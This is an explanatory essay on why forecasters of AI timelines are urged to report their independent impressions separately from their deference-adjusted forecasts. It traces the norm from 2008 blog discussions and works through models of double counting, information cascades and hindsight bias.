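# Reporting independent impressions separately from all-things-considered forecasts of AI timelines

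## The two numbers and the history of the norm

A forecaster can hold two estimates of when AI will reach some milestone. Suppose she studies the question for a few months and concludes that there is an even chance of human-level AI by 2045. She also knows that a large group of other forecasters puts the even-chance date at 2033. She finds no flaw in her own reasoning but has no special reason to think she is better at this than they are, so she moves her estimate halfway towards theirs, to 2039. Her independent impression is 2045, which is what she would believe if she gave no weight to the mere fact that other people hold their opinions. Her all-things-considered forecast is 2039, which also takes account of what others believe and how reliable they seem. Since 2008, writers in the rationalist community (bloggers and readers interested in reasoning well) and the overlapping effective altruism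 movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money) have recommended that forecasters keep the two numbers separate and say which one they are giving.

Both of her numbers are medians. In this literature, an AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined level, and the median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that it will have done so. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that as of February 2026, forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave on average a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, which makes 2033 the median. Two people with the same median can still disagree considerably about the next three years.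 They can also mean different things by AGI, which Metaculus defines with four conditions that 80,000 Hours considers inadequate.

### Aird's definitions and norms

The usual definitions of the two terms come from a short post that Michael Aird, an effective-altruist researcher, published on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2021. Under his definition, a forecaster's independent impression may take into account other people's reasons, so far as the forecaster knows them, but not the fact that those people believe what they do.

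Suppose a colleague tells the forecaster that AGI will come by 2030 because the computing power used in AI systems is growing faster than she had assumed. If she looks at the growth figures, finds them convincing and shortens her timeline, the change belongs in her independent impression, even though the colleague prompted her to look. If she can't follow the argument but shortens her timeline anyway because the colleague is usually right about such things, she is deferring, and the change belongs only in her all-things-considered forecast.

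Aird tries to follow three norms and thinks it would be good if others did too. He tries to keep track of his impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable stating an impression even when people with more expertise disagree, and to make clear which kind of opinion he is giving whenever he gives one. One reason he gives is to avoid information cascades, in which people follow earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, so their evidence never becomes public.

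Aird tries to base every decision on his all-things-considered belief rather than his independent impression. For example, it seemed plausible to him that an unrecoverable dystopia was more likely than extinction, and that such dystopias deserved more attention than they got. Few people who had thought hard about these risks seemed to agree, so he moved somewhat towards their view and used the adjusted belief to choose his research and career. He still sometimes reported his unadjusted view, because a community whose members never do so may become too certain and too uniform in its beliefs.

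### From a blog comment to a norm

The idea came out of an argument about conformity. In April 2008, Hal Finney discussed the results of Solomon Asch's classic experiments in *Conformity Questions* (Finney, 2008), a post on *Overcoming Bias*, then a group blog and the forerunner of the rationalist site LessWrong. Each participant in the experiments had to answer a simple question of perception after the rest of the group had given the same wrong answer. Finney noted that a quarter of the participants never went along with the group, that only 5% did so on all twelve occasions, and that 32% of the answers were wrong overall. He was dismayed that people conformed so little, whereas the usual lesson is that they conform too readily. He thought that when eight people contradict one person's eyes, the eight are usually right and the sensible thing is to conform.

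If everyone took that advice, though, nobody could learn what anyone had seen for themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Independent impression* (2022) records a comment in which a reader, Rolf Nelson, complained that there was no accepted term for "the opinion of each person, before they factored in the opinions of the others".

Finney discussed this the same day in *Naming Beliefs* (2008), using the example of guessing the number of beans in a jar. When people call out their guesses in turn, later guessers adjust towards earlier ones, perhaps without noticing, and the group does worse than when everyone writes a guess down. He wrote that the unadjusted belief is therefore arguably more helpful to know, even for "majoritarians", who intend to adopt the majority view in the end. He asked readers to suggest a name for this kind of belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who went on to found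 LessWrong, suggested "independent impression", "initial thought" and "uncorrected impression"; the economist Robin Hanson suggested "independent belief" and "first impression". Anna Salamon and others seconded "independent impression", but the thread reached no clear agreement. One reply said that the practice resembles hypocrisy and defended it as such, because someone who argues for an unpopular position while following the majority in practice helps everyone else by giving a hearing to a position that might otherwise get none.

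A year later, the distinction appeared in a proposal for how a community should talk. In *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, Salamon and Rayhawk (2009) asked whether simple habits, like washing one's hands, could help accurate beliefs spread and keep inaccurate ones contained, even when the people passing them on can't tell which are which. One candidate was to pass on only what one has checked for oneself. They thought this would prevent some group errors but be extremely restrictive, because any one person can check so little. Nelson's distinction seemed to be a less restrictive way to get the same protection. People could keep sharing beliefs they owed to others, provided they labelled them so that nobody would mistake a repeated belief for new evidence.

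Salamon and Rayhawk define an "individual impression" more strictly than Aird does, as resting only on evidence that the person has verified. An argument that a forecaster has heard, understood and found persuasive but never checked would count towards her impression under Aird's definition but not under theirs. Hanson, commenting on the post, called the labelling idea its most promising concrete suggestion and asked where the cutoff would be. If one person looked a fact up in an encyclopedia last week and another vaguely remembers doing so years ago, which of them has an impression and which a belief? Aird's wording avoids most of this problem because it excludes other people's opinions on the question at issue but keeps the ordinary facts that everybody learns second-hand.

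Hardly anyone used the distinction for some years after that. It came back in 2017, largely through Katja Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI experts about timelines. In *Impression track records*, Grace (2017) proposed scoring people's impressions separately from their beliefs. In a comment, she defined a belief as the view a person would bet on after allowing that people with different impressions may be about as reliable as they are. In her example, a friend's new project strikes her as stupid and certain to fail, but several other friends who do similar work are excited about it. Her impression is that the project is unpromising, but she believes it will probably succeed.

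That autumn Gregory Lewis independently drew the same distinction, while favouring much stronger deference to others. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argued that in nearly all cases people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other person equally well placed to judge. His main argument is from symmetry. He considers two equally able people who share all their evidence and still disagree. An outsider who knew only their two probabilities would have no reason to favour either, and so would split the difference. Lewis argues that the two people have no better reason to favour either probability than the outsider does.

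Lewis saw that when everyone in a community reasons this way, it soon becomes hard to tell what anyone originally thought. In the Forum version of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, he separated "credence by my lights" from "credence all things considered" (a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) and gave a short numerical example of how an adjusted probability distorts an average. He called it ironic that the credence by one's own lights, which he thought people should mostly disregard in forming their beliefs, was usually the most helpful one to publish, while the all-things-considered credence was mostly for private use. Claire Zabel replied that she had heard people call the two "impressions" and "beliefs", which she found less clunky. She wanted people to state both, or the personal view if they stated only one. She worried that this nuance would be lost as calls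 for modesty spread, and that people would publish only the adjusted number. Lewis agreed that the risk was real. He also allowed that it might be worth working as if an impression that contradicts the experts were right, while continuing to believe the experts, because the work could turn up something important.

The next attempt was a teaching entry called "Share Impressions Before Credences", which Gertler (2018) drafted for *EA Concepts* while on trial for a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism. In it, two friends, Aaron and Max, forecast the weather equally well. Aaron says there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. Max had thought 80%, but he averages the two figures and now thinks 70%. When Aaron asks for his view, Max says 70%, and Aaron averages that with his own 60% to get 65%. Max's 70% already included Aaron's estimate, so Aaron counted his own estimate twice. Had Max said 80%,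 both would have reached 70%. A reader remarked that everyone seemed to agree with this principle but hardly anyone practised it. Gertler agreed and suggested that a stock phrase might help, such as "let's both give our impressions before we update".

Aird's post followed three years later. He said that neither the terms nor the norms were original to him. He wanted a short description to link to whenever he gave someone his independent impression or asked for theirs.

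### Inside views and gut reactions

Many people, including Lewis at several points, say "inside view" when they mean an independent impression. But forecasters already use the phrase for reasoning from the particulars of a case, often with a causal model of how the outcome would come about. They use "outside view" for putting the case in a class of similar ones and asking how those turned out. One commenter on Lewis's post pointed out that a person can take an outside view without deferring to anybody.

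Suppose the forecaster from the opening example has a model of AI progress, built from trends in computing power, that gives a median of 2040. She then adds five years because enthusiasts for earlier technologies tended to expect them too soon. That is outside-view reasoning, but she has still given no weight to anyone's opinion about when AGI will arrive, so her independent impression is 2045, not the model's 2040. Another commenter, describing how people talked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, suggested three labels for this situation: the inside-view model (2040), the all-things-considered private signal (2045) and the all-things-considered belief (2039). Someone who reports an "inside view" on timelines could mean either the model's output or the private signal, which are five years apart in her case.

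An independent impression is a considered judgement that leaves out the influence of other people's views, though the word "impression" can suggest a gut reaction. "First impression" was one of the names proposed in 2008. A reader of Grace's post said he instinctively took "impression" to mean the fast, automatic response that psychologists call System 1, then worked out that she meant a considered judgement. Forming an independent impression can take an afternoon or a year, and the label doesn't show how long it took.

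### Clarke's version for AI timelines

This matters for timelines because many people who quote a date may not have worked it out themselves. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, observed that it had become fashionable to ask people for their timelines and to have an answer. He suspected that only a small fraction of those who answered had formed an independent impression. If so, he wrote, people were probably treating one another's views as independent when everything they knew about timelines came from the same ten people or so. The figure of ten is illustrative, and Clarke offered no count to support his suspicion, though he attached a short survey to find out whom people deferred to.

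He named several harms that might follow. People could hold their timelines too firmly because they thought they had more evidence than they did. The community could come to think it had more or less settled the question, just from hearing the same views repeated. Groups of people who mostly talk to each other could converge on a date for no good reason. He added that this is not always bad, since it is useful to have different groups doing serious work on different assumptions. Finally, people who never discuss how they defer never have to check whether their method makes sense.

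Clarke's recommendations differ a little from Aird's norms. Aird asks people who have two numbers to say which one they are giving, while Clarke asks people who have no impression of their own to say whom they are deferring to and how, instead of saying only "median 2040". He also suggests asking anyone who offers a timeline how they arrived at it. In one of his sample answers, the speaker has spent thirty minutes putting their own numbers into Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" framework, which uses the computation that brains and evolution perform to estimate when AI developers could afford a transformative system. The speaker gets a median of 2030 but admits to not knowing Cotra's report well enough to judge all its assumptions. In another, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question most. In a third, the speaker says, "I don't have independent views and I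 honestly don't know who to defer to".

Readers of the post raised two objections to its vocabulary. One pointed out that "deference" can mean adopting another person's probability outright, moving towards it, or counting it as evidence for whatever that person thinks likely, and that these can lead to different forecasts. A forecaster who is 95% sure of AGI by 2050 and hears 80% from someone she respects will move down, even though that person also thinks AGI by 2050 is likely. The second sense, moving towards, fits the norm. The other objection concerns Aird's rule about reasons. When somebody gives technical reasons for saying that AI is a certain number of years away, a listener may believe that the reasons persuaded her when they only gave her an excuse to trust the speaker. Clarke replied that he had done this many times himself.

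Forecasters who follow the norm run into the same difficulty. One of them explains in a footnote to *Broad timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the probabilities in the main text are somewhat closer to a "non-deference view" than to the full all-things-considered one, in order to avoid deference cascades. The forecaster finds it hard to separate the two completely because their views grew out of conversations with a wide range of people. Deference makes the distribution a bit wider and its median later, but also raises the probability of very short timelines. The published probabilities therefore fall between an independent impression and an all-things-considered forecast, which readers can't tell without the footnote.

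## How adjusted forecasts mislead the people who read them

### Three people and an average

When readers can't tell how much of a forecast came from other people, they can easily treat all of it as the forecaster's own judgement. Lewis gives an example of what then goes wrong. Adam, Beatrice and Charlie are equally good judges of some claim. Judging independently, Adam gives it a probability of 0.8, and Beatrice and Charlie each give it 0.4. The average is 0.53.

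Beatrice starts at 0.4, hears Adam's 0.8, and splits the difference, moving to 0.6. Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie, whose own number is 0.4, then hears 0.8 and 0.6 and averages all three to get 0.6. But half of Beatrice's 0.6 came from Adam, so Charlie's average includes "one-and-a-half helpings" of Adam's view and only half a helping of Beatrice's.

The error grows with the next listener, even though each person does something that looks sensible. Charlie now says 0.6 as well, so a fourth person, who has no view of her own, hears 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 and averages them to 0.67. Her figure gives Adam's own judgement three times the weight of Beatrice's and six times the weight of Charlie's. She thinks the claim is twice as likely to be true as false, but the average of the three people's own judgements is only slightly better than even odds.

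The average would have been correct if Adam had moved to 0.6 as Beatrice did, because Charlie would then have averaged 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 and got 0.53. So the average goes wrong when deference runs mostly in one direction, as it would if many people took their timelines from a few well-known forecasters. Even when deference runs equally both ways, a listener who hears 0.6 twice will think that Adam and Beatrice agree, when their independent impressions were 0.4 apart.

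### Ten forecasters and one source

Averaging guesses improves accuracy because independent errors partly cancel. As Lewis notes, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of ten independent guesses is about three times as accurate as a single guess. Much of this gain is lost when people defer to others' views.

Suppose ten forecasters have independent impressions, x₁ to x₁₀, of the median year for AGI. The impressions scatter around the right answer with variance s², so s is the typical error of one forecaster. The first forecaster publishes x₁. The other nine read it and move part of the way towards it before publishing their own numbers:

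rᵢ = (1 − d)xᵢ + d·x₁

Here rᵢ is the number that forecaster i reports and d is the deference weight. (For the first forecaster the formula gives r₁ = x₁, so it covers all ten.) Adding up the reports and dividing by ten gives

average = [(1 + 9d)/10]·x₁ + [(1 − d)/10]·(x₂ + … + x₁₀)

At d = 0.5, the first forecaster's impression makes up 55% of the average and each of the others makes up 5%. Suppose the first forecaster's median is 2033 and the other nine have impressions of 2045, like the forecaster in the opening example. The ten impressions average about 2044, but the nine report 2039, so the ten reports average about 2038. Taking the median of the reports wouldn't help, because all nine have moved halfway towards 2033.

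The reports also look more reliable than they are. All ten contain the same term, d·x₁, which shifts them together and adds nothing to the differences between them. Those differences are therefore (1 − d) times as large as the differences between the impressions, or half as large at d = 0.5. A reader who takes the reports for independent estimates sees a spread of about 0.5s, divides by √10, and concludes that the average has a standard error (its typical distance from the right answer) of about 0.16s. To find the true figure, square each impression's weight and add:

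variance of the average = (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²)s² = 0.325s²

The square root is 0.57s, more than three times what the reader thinks. For n forecasters and any d, the variance is s²[1 + (n − 1)d²]/n, which gives the following for ten forecasters.

| Deference weight d | First forecaster's share of the average | Spread of the reports | Standard error a naive reader infers | True standard error | Equivalent number of independent forecasters |
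|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.00s | 0.32s | 0.32s | 10 |
| 0.25 | 33% | 0.75s | 0.24s | 0.40s | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.50s | 0.16s | 0.57s | 3.1 |
| 0.75 | 78% | 0.25s | 0.08s | 0.78s | 1.6 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.00s | 1 |

If s is ten years and d is 0.5, the reader thinks the average is typically off by about a year and a half, when its typical error is nearly six years. Assuming normally distributed errors, a 95% confidence interval that the reader calculates from the reports would contain the right answer only about 40% of the time. Recruiting more forecasters of the same kind doesn't fix this, because the true standard error never falls below d·s, which is five years here, while the reader's estimate of it keeps shrinking towards zero.

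Each of the nine was right, from their own point of view, to defer to the first forecaster, because doing so cut their typical error from s to 0.71s, as Lewis's argument for splitting the difference implies. But deferring made the average of the ten less accurate, raising its typical error from 0.32s to 0.57s. The exception is a first forecaster who really is far better than the rest. The 55% weight that the first forecaster's impression now has in the average would be right if that impression contained as much information as eleven of the others' put together.

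Deferring to a crowd forecast is less harmful than deferring to one person, but it still gives more weight to whoever reports early. If the ten forecasters report in turn and each moves halfway towards the average of the reports so far, the first person's impression gets 35% of the weight in the final average and the last person's gets 5%. The true standard error is then 0.42s.

A cautious reader will suspect that some forecasters deferred to others but can't work out how much from the reports alone. For example, the same ten reports, with a spread of two and a half years, could come from two very different situations. If nobody deferred and the forecasters really do agree that closely, the average has a standard error of about ten months. If their impressions had a spread of ten years and nine of them deferred with a weight of 0.75, the standard error is nearly eight years.

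### Working back to the impression

A reader who knows the deference weight and the number a forecaster deferred to can undo the adjustment by rearranging the formula for rᵢ:

xᵢ = (rᵢ − d·x₁)/(1 − d)

For the forecaster who reports 2039 after moving halfway towards 2033, this gives (2039 − 0.5 × 2033)/0.5 = 2045. A reader therefore learns as much from "2039, which is halfway between my own view and so-and-so's 2033" as from both of the forecaster's numbers. So following Clarke's advice to say whom one is deferring to, and how, can give readers the same information as following Aird's advice to keep two numbers, provided that "how" includes a weight. If the source's number also reflects deference, the reader can still recover this forecaster's impression, but would have to do the same calculation for the source before combining the two impressions.

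In the example with ten forecasters and d = 0.5, averaging the recovered impressions gives each of the nine later reports a weight of 0.2 and the first report a weight of minus 0.8. The first report's weight is negative because the other nine reports already include the first forecaster's view several times over, so the reader has to subtract most of it. Economists have found the same effect in models of how people learn from one another's choices. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) cite a 2014 result by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin that in virtually all settings rational people should imitate others only to a limited extent and should often do the reverse, because earlier imitation has made the group's behaviour so redundant. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin think it unrealistic to expect people to correct for this fully.

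The calculation also becomes less reliable as deference increases. A reader who guesses a weight of 0.6 when the true one is 0.5 gets an impression of 2048 instead of 2045, which may not matter much. At a true weight of 0.9, however, rounding the reported year by six months shifts the recovered impression by five years. At d = 1, the forecaster has only repeated x₁, and the formula divides by zero. Readers could then learn what she would have thought alone only if she has worked that out and reports it as a second number.

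### Yes-or-no answers and cascades

Far more information can disappear when people give only a yes or a no. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the standard model of this. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a related model in the same year.

In the model by Bikhchandani and his co-authors, people choose one at a time whether to adopt some practice, and each can see what everyone before them chose but not why. The question could equally be whether AGI will arrive by 2040, with yes and no equally likely at the start. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which in this example points to the right answer 70% of the time. Everyone reasons correctly and wants only to be right, and anyone who finds the two answers equally likely tosses a coin.

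The first person has only her own evidence, so she goes by that. Suppose she says yes. The second person can tell that her evidence pointed to yes. If his does too, he says yes. If his points to no, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

If he also says yes, the third person doesn't know whether he had evidence for yes or tossed a coin, but she can work out the odds. If the true answer is yes, the first two people both say yes with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.15) = 0.595. If the true answer is no, they both say yes with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.195. Two yeses therefore make yes about 75% likely. If her own evidence points to no, the probability of yes falls to 57%, which is still above half, so she says yes.

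The third person would have said yes whatever her evidence was. The fourth person knows this, so he learns nothing from her answer and faces the same choice she did. He says yes too, and so does everyone after him. This is an information cascade. The thousandth person hears 999 yeses, but if he reasons correctly, he gives all 999 together no more weight than the first two.

If the first two people disagree, their answers cancel out and the third person starts over. After two people there is a 59.5% chance of a cascade on the right answer, a 19.5% chance of one on the wrong answer and a 21% chance of none yet. Each fresh start has the same odds, so about 25% of queues end in a wrong cascade (0.195/(0.595 + 0.195)). One person relying on private evidence alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of any length does barely better than its first member. If 25 people wrote down what their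 evidence suggested before hearing anyone else, a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The 25% depends partly on the assumption that people flip a coin when there is a tie. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey of this literature, has them follow their own evidence instead. The second person's answer then always reveals his evidence, and the share of wrong cascades falls to about 16%. Under either rule, the order in which people speak matters a great deal. Two people with evidence for yes followed by two with evidence for no will start a yes cascade, but the same four people in the opposite order will start a no cascade.

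If everyone knows that the first speaker's evidence is slightly better than their own, the second person follows her even when his evidence disagrees, and everyone after him also relies on her evidence alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person on would be better off if the first speaker were slightly less well informed than the rest, because the second person would then use his own evidence. According to the 2021 survey, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which avoids this problem.

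Cascades break easily because so little evidence lies behind them. One public piece of evidence, even one slightly weaker than each person's private evidence, is enough to make the next person use their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how many queues are in the correct cascade by the thousandth person when private evidence is right 75% of the time. The figure is 81% with no public evidence, 86% with an average of one public release per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

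### Graded answers and naive readers

Timelines are usually given as years or probabilities, which can express much finer differences than yes or no. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, showed that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, their choices generally converge on the correct one. Suppose five people each state a probability of yes in turn, after hearing the earlier answers. The first two have evidence for yes and the next three have evidence for no, all of it 70% reliable. The first says 70%, the second 84% and the third 70%. If the third person could only answer yes or no, she would have said yes and her evidence would have been lost, but the drop from 84% to 70% reveals it. The fourth person says 50% and the fifth 30%, which is the right conclusion from two pieces of evidence for yes and three for no. Each number already includes all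 the evidence before it, so a reader who understands how the numbers were produced needs only the last one.

This works only if small changes in what people believe lead to small changes in what they say. In Banerjee's model, people also choose from a continuous range, but they gain nothing unless they pick exactly the right point. They therefore have no reason to shade an answer towards their own evidence, and wrong cascades return. Rounding can also hide small changes, though its effect is limited. Eyster and Rabin (2010) derive an upper limit on how often people who reason correctly can settle on complete certainty in the wrong answer. With evidence that is 70% reliable, the limit is 43% when there are two possible answers and about 2% when people can give any multiple of 10%.

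Eyster and Rabin's main concern is with people who don't reason correctly. They suppose that each person takes every earlier report to reflect only that speaker's private evidence, forgetting that the speakers also listened to each other. They call this "inferential naïvety", and it is the same mistake that Charlie made. The third person counts the first person's evidence twice, once from the first report and once from the second. The fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. Here are the same five people again, if each is naive in this way and doesn't know how strong anyone else's evidence is:

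| Person | Private evidence | Correct report | Naive report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for yes | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | for yes | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | for no | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | for no | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | for no | 30% | 99.9% |

Most of the evidence is against the claim, and the fifth person is all but certain of it.

Eyster and Rabin simulated longer queues in which private evidence ranged from worthless to almost conclusive. In about 11% of the naive queues, the tenth person gave a true claim a probability of 5% or less, compared with 0.2% of the queues of correct reasoners. People who weigh evidence properly and start from even odds can be 99% sure of a falsehood no more than about 1% of the time.

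New evidence doesn't necessarily correct naive people's mistakes either. In another version of the model, three people take turns speaking forever, each with a new piece of private evidence every time. Any of them could eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two, yet all three can become certain of the wrong answer by listening to each other. This doesn't happen if each person hears only the report just before their own, because nobody then hears two overlapping reports.

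Eyster and Rabin say that their naive people are an extreme case, but people do make this mistake. In an experiment reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people fail to allow for double counting when the messages they receive overlap, though the degree of neglect varies a good deal between people. On their measure of neglect, where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it, the median was 0.68 with overlapping messages and 0.05 with separate ones. The median was still 0.65 when Enke and Zimmermann raised the stakes, but fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. So people can often make the correction when they can see how the messages overlap, but someone reading a list of published timelines usually can't see how the forecasts overlap.

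Readers can know that people defer to others and still be misled if they misjudge how common it is. Bohren (2016) modelled a group in which only some people watch what others do, and those who do may misjudge how common watching is. If they think it is much rarer than it is, they can become certain of the wrong answer. If they think it is much more common, they discount other people's choices so heavily that their beliefs never settle. They are certain to end up choosing correctly only if their estimate is roughly right.

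Strict cascades are therefore probably less of a danger for numerical timelines than readers mistaking the reports for separate evidence, even though experimenters have produced cascades in the laboratory. A forecaster who moves most of the way towards a famous forecast of 2033 but reports 2035 still reveals something about their own view, and new AI systems keep providing the kind of public evidence that breaks cascades. But readers don't know how much each forecaster deferred, and they can't tell from the forecasts alone, because heavy deference and real agreement look the same.

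Something close to a cascade can still happen when people decide whether to form an impression at all. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues consider private evidence that takes effort to get. The second person in the yes-or-no queue shouldn't get any, however little effort it takes, because evidence against the first person's answer would only bring him to a tie. Nobody after him should either, so the whole queue follows the first person. The problem remains with graded answers, because at some point another piece of evidence improves the answer too little to be worth the effort. Forecasters can copy in seconds a timeline that might take them months to work out, and those who do are reporting with d = 1.

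### Evidence that everybody shares

Even if every forecaster published an independent impression, the impressions would not be fully independent of each other. Under Aird's definition, an impression leaves out other people's opinions but not their arguments, and people who forecast AI tend to read the same arguments. Ten forecasters could each put their own numbers into Cotra's bio anchors framework without deferring to her or anyone else. But if the framework leaves out something important, all ten would be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove the error.

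If shared evidence gives any two impressions a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n impressions is s²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, which is the earlier formula with ρ in place of d². A correlation of 0.25 among ten forecasters who never defer therefore reduces the accuracy of their average as much as nine of them moving halfway towards the first would. In both cases the standard error is 0.57s, and the average is about as accurate as that of three independent forecasters. Shared evidence misleads a naive reader somewhat less, because the forecasts spread more widely and the reader would infer a standard error of 0.27s instead of 0.16s.

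Disclosure helps much less when forecasters have relied on the same argument. A reader who knows whom a forecaster deferred to, and by how much, can subtract the deference and recover the forecaster's own earlier judgement. If ten people all relied on bio anchors, though, there may be no separate judgement to recover. A reader who knew this could widen the error bars or give the group less weight, and some methods of combining forecasts try to correct for shared evidence. But only someone who approached the question differently could supply the evidence that the ten lack.

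## Whether people can set aside what others think

A forecaster can report both numbers only if she can still work out her independent impression after hearing what others think. By the time someone asks for her timeline, she has usually heard other people's timelines and learned many of her arguments from the same people.

### How opinions get into an impression

In a comment on *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, Hanson doubted that evidence divides neatly into first-hand and second-hand. Another reader of the post noted that speakers of some languages have to divide it anyway. In Eastern Pomo, a language of northern California, a verb takes one of four endings depending on whether the speaker knows something directly, sensed it without seeing it, inferred it or heard it from somebody. So people can routinely sort their evidence, at least roughly. But "heard it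 from somebody" covers both the price of a chip and a forecast of AGI, which the norm requires people to separate.

Other people's opinions can also affect which arguments a person hears. Emrik, a reader of Clarke's post, also warned that arguments have usually been heavily filtered before anyone hears them. String theorists are the obvious people to ask about string theory, but few of them would have entered the field without believing in it. Similarly, in one survey, about 70% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all the philosophers surveyed. If people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and write about it, someone could judge every argument she hears on its merits and still end up with a skewed impression.

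A forecaster can defer to opinions that nobody has expressed yet. In the 2017 discussion about scoring impressions separately, one participant described putting something at 20%, expecting the person he was about to talk to to say 60%, and so already believing 40% before they spoke. Even his 20% drew on estimates he had picked up from others on related questions. He thought forecasters' "impressions" probably become more accurate the more often they anticipate others in this way, but at some point also become less useful.

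In *Six Roles for Inclination* (2024), the philosopher Zach Barnett offers a test that resolves many of these cases. He asks whether another person's opinion is an essential part of the justification for a view, not whether it prompted the view. In his examples, Ash solves logic problems in a team with Violet, who is better at them. In one case, Ash sees that Violet has the opposite answer, rechecks her own work and finds a slip. The corrected answer is Ash's own, because she can defend it without mentioning Violet.

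In the other case, Ash is asked whether a formula is a tautology. She correctly works out that it is true on every line of its truth table and remembers that "tautology" means a logical truth. But Violet disagrees, so Ash decides that the word probably means a contradiction and changes her answer. She does all the reasoning herself, but her only reason for the new definition is Violet's answer, so her inclination hasn't changed.

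The same thing can happen in a spreadsheet. Suppose the forecaster with a median of 2045 sees the crowd's 2033, checks her model, finds that she mistyped a growth rate, corrects it, and gets 2038. That is her new independent impression. Suppose instead that she finds no mistake but decides that she must have overestimated how much computing power AGI needs. She lowers that figure until the model gives a date closer to the crowd's, again 2038. In this case she has deferred to the crowd, even though the number came out of her own model.

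Barnett's test is about how an impression is justified, but double counting also depends on what caused the impression. A forecaster who rechecks her work only when the crowd disagrees with her will tend to find the mistakes that separate her from the crowd and miss the ones that bring her closer to it. Her impression would then drift towards the crowd even though every correction passed the test.

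### A forecaster who changes two parameters

A harder case is a forecaster who reads a long report on timelines, such as Cotra's on bio anchors, and accepts its framework but changes two parameters. If the model then gives a 55% chance of AGI by 2040, it is unclear whether that is her independent impression.

Whether each part belongs to her independent impression depends on why she holds it. The two parameters she changed belong to it if she changed them because she looked at spending data and found the report's figures too low. The parameters she left alone belong to it only if she examined them and found them reasonable. If she left them alone because she assumed the author had thought about them, she was deferring. Aird's definition allows her impression to include chip prices and other published facts.

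The framework matters most, and people can easily think they have judged it for themselves when they have only followed it. *Six Roles for Inclination* suggests a check based on the philosopher Alison Hills's view that someone who understands why a claim is true can explain it, defend the explanation against objections and refute the alternatives. A forecaster who can do these things for the framework has her own view of it, while one who can only repeat the outline is probably trusting the author.

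Suppose that, judging only by the arguments, she thinks there is an even chance that the framework is sound. If it isn't, she would put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 20%. Because the author is an expert, she raises her confidence in the framework to 80%. Then

independent impression = 0.5 × 55% + 0.5 × 20% = 37.5%

all-things-considered forecast = 0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 20% = 48%

The model's 55% is what she would believe if she were certain of the framework, so it is neither her independent impression nor her all-things-considered forecast. Someone who changes two parameters and reports the result has not considered how far to trust the rest of the model. She could report it accurately as "55% in this report's framework with my own figures for two inputs, and I'd give the framework even odds".

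So a forecaster can draw a usable boundary for each part of a forecast, even where a single label for the whole would mislead, but she still has to decide which opinions to leave out. Barnett concedes that some opinions are ordinary evidence. A historian working out what a dead philosopher believed may rely on what the philosopher's contemporaries thought he believed, because some of them had spoken to him. For timelines, the purpose of the norm suggests leaving out any forecast that a reader might also count separately. The forecaster could then use a chip engineer's opinion about future prices, but not the same engineer's date for AGI. This rule works less well for opinions on narrower questions that nearly settle the main one, such as when AI will automate AI research.

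### Experiments on ignoring what one knows

People may know where the boundary lies and still be unable to keep to it. Psychologists have tested whether people can disregard something they know, although mostly with facts rather than forecasts. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, each with four possible outcomes. One described a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the description. The others also read that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of every four of these groups. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the description.

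In all 24 comparisons, the students who had read that an outcome happened thought it more likely than those who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Those who read that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% for those who read no outcome. Fischhoff then gave 80 other students the same descriptions and outcomes and asked them to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. These students still overestimated what they would have known.

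Being told an outcome also changed which facts students considered relevant. One sentence in the description said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.8 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for those told no outcome and 4.1 for those who read of a Gurkha victory. This effect makes it harder to separate reasons from opinions. A forecaster who knows that the crowd says 2033 may find the arguments for short timelines more relevant than she otherwise would, and then sincerely report that the arguments persuaded her.

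FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists two failed replications and one successful one. Seda and colleagues (2025), who reported one of the failures, concluded that Fischhoff's original experiment replicates poorly. Chen and colleagues (2021) successfully replicated the second experiment, in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. That task is closest to what forecasters must do under the norm, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

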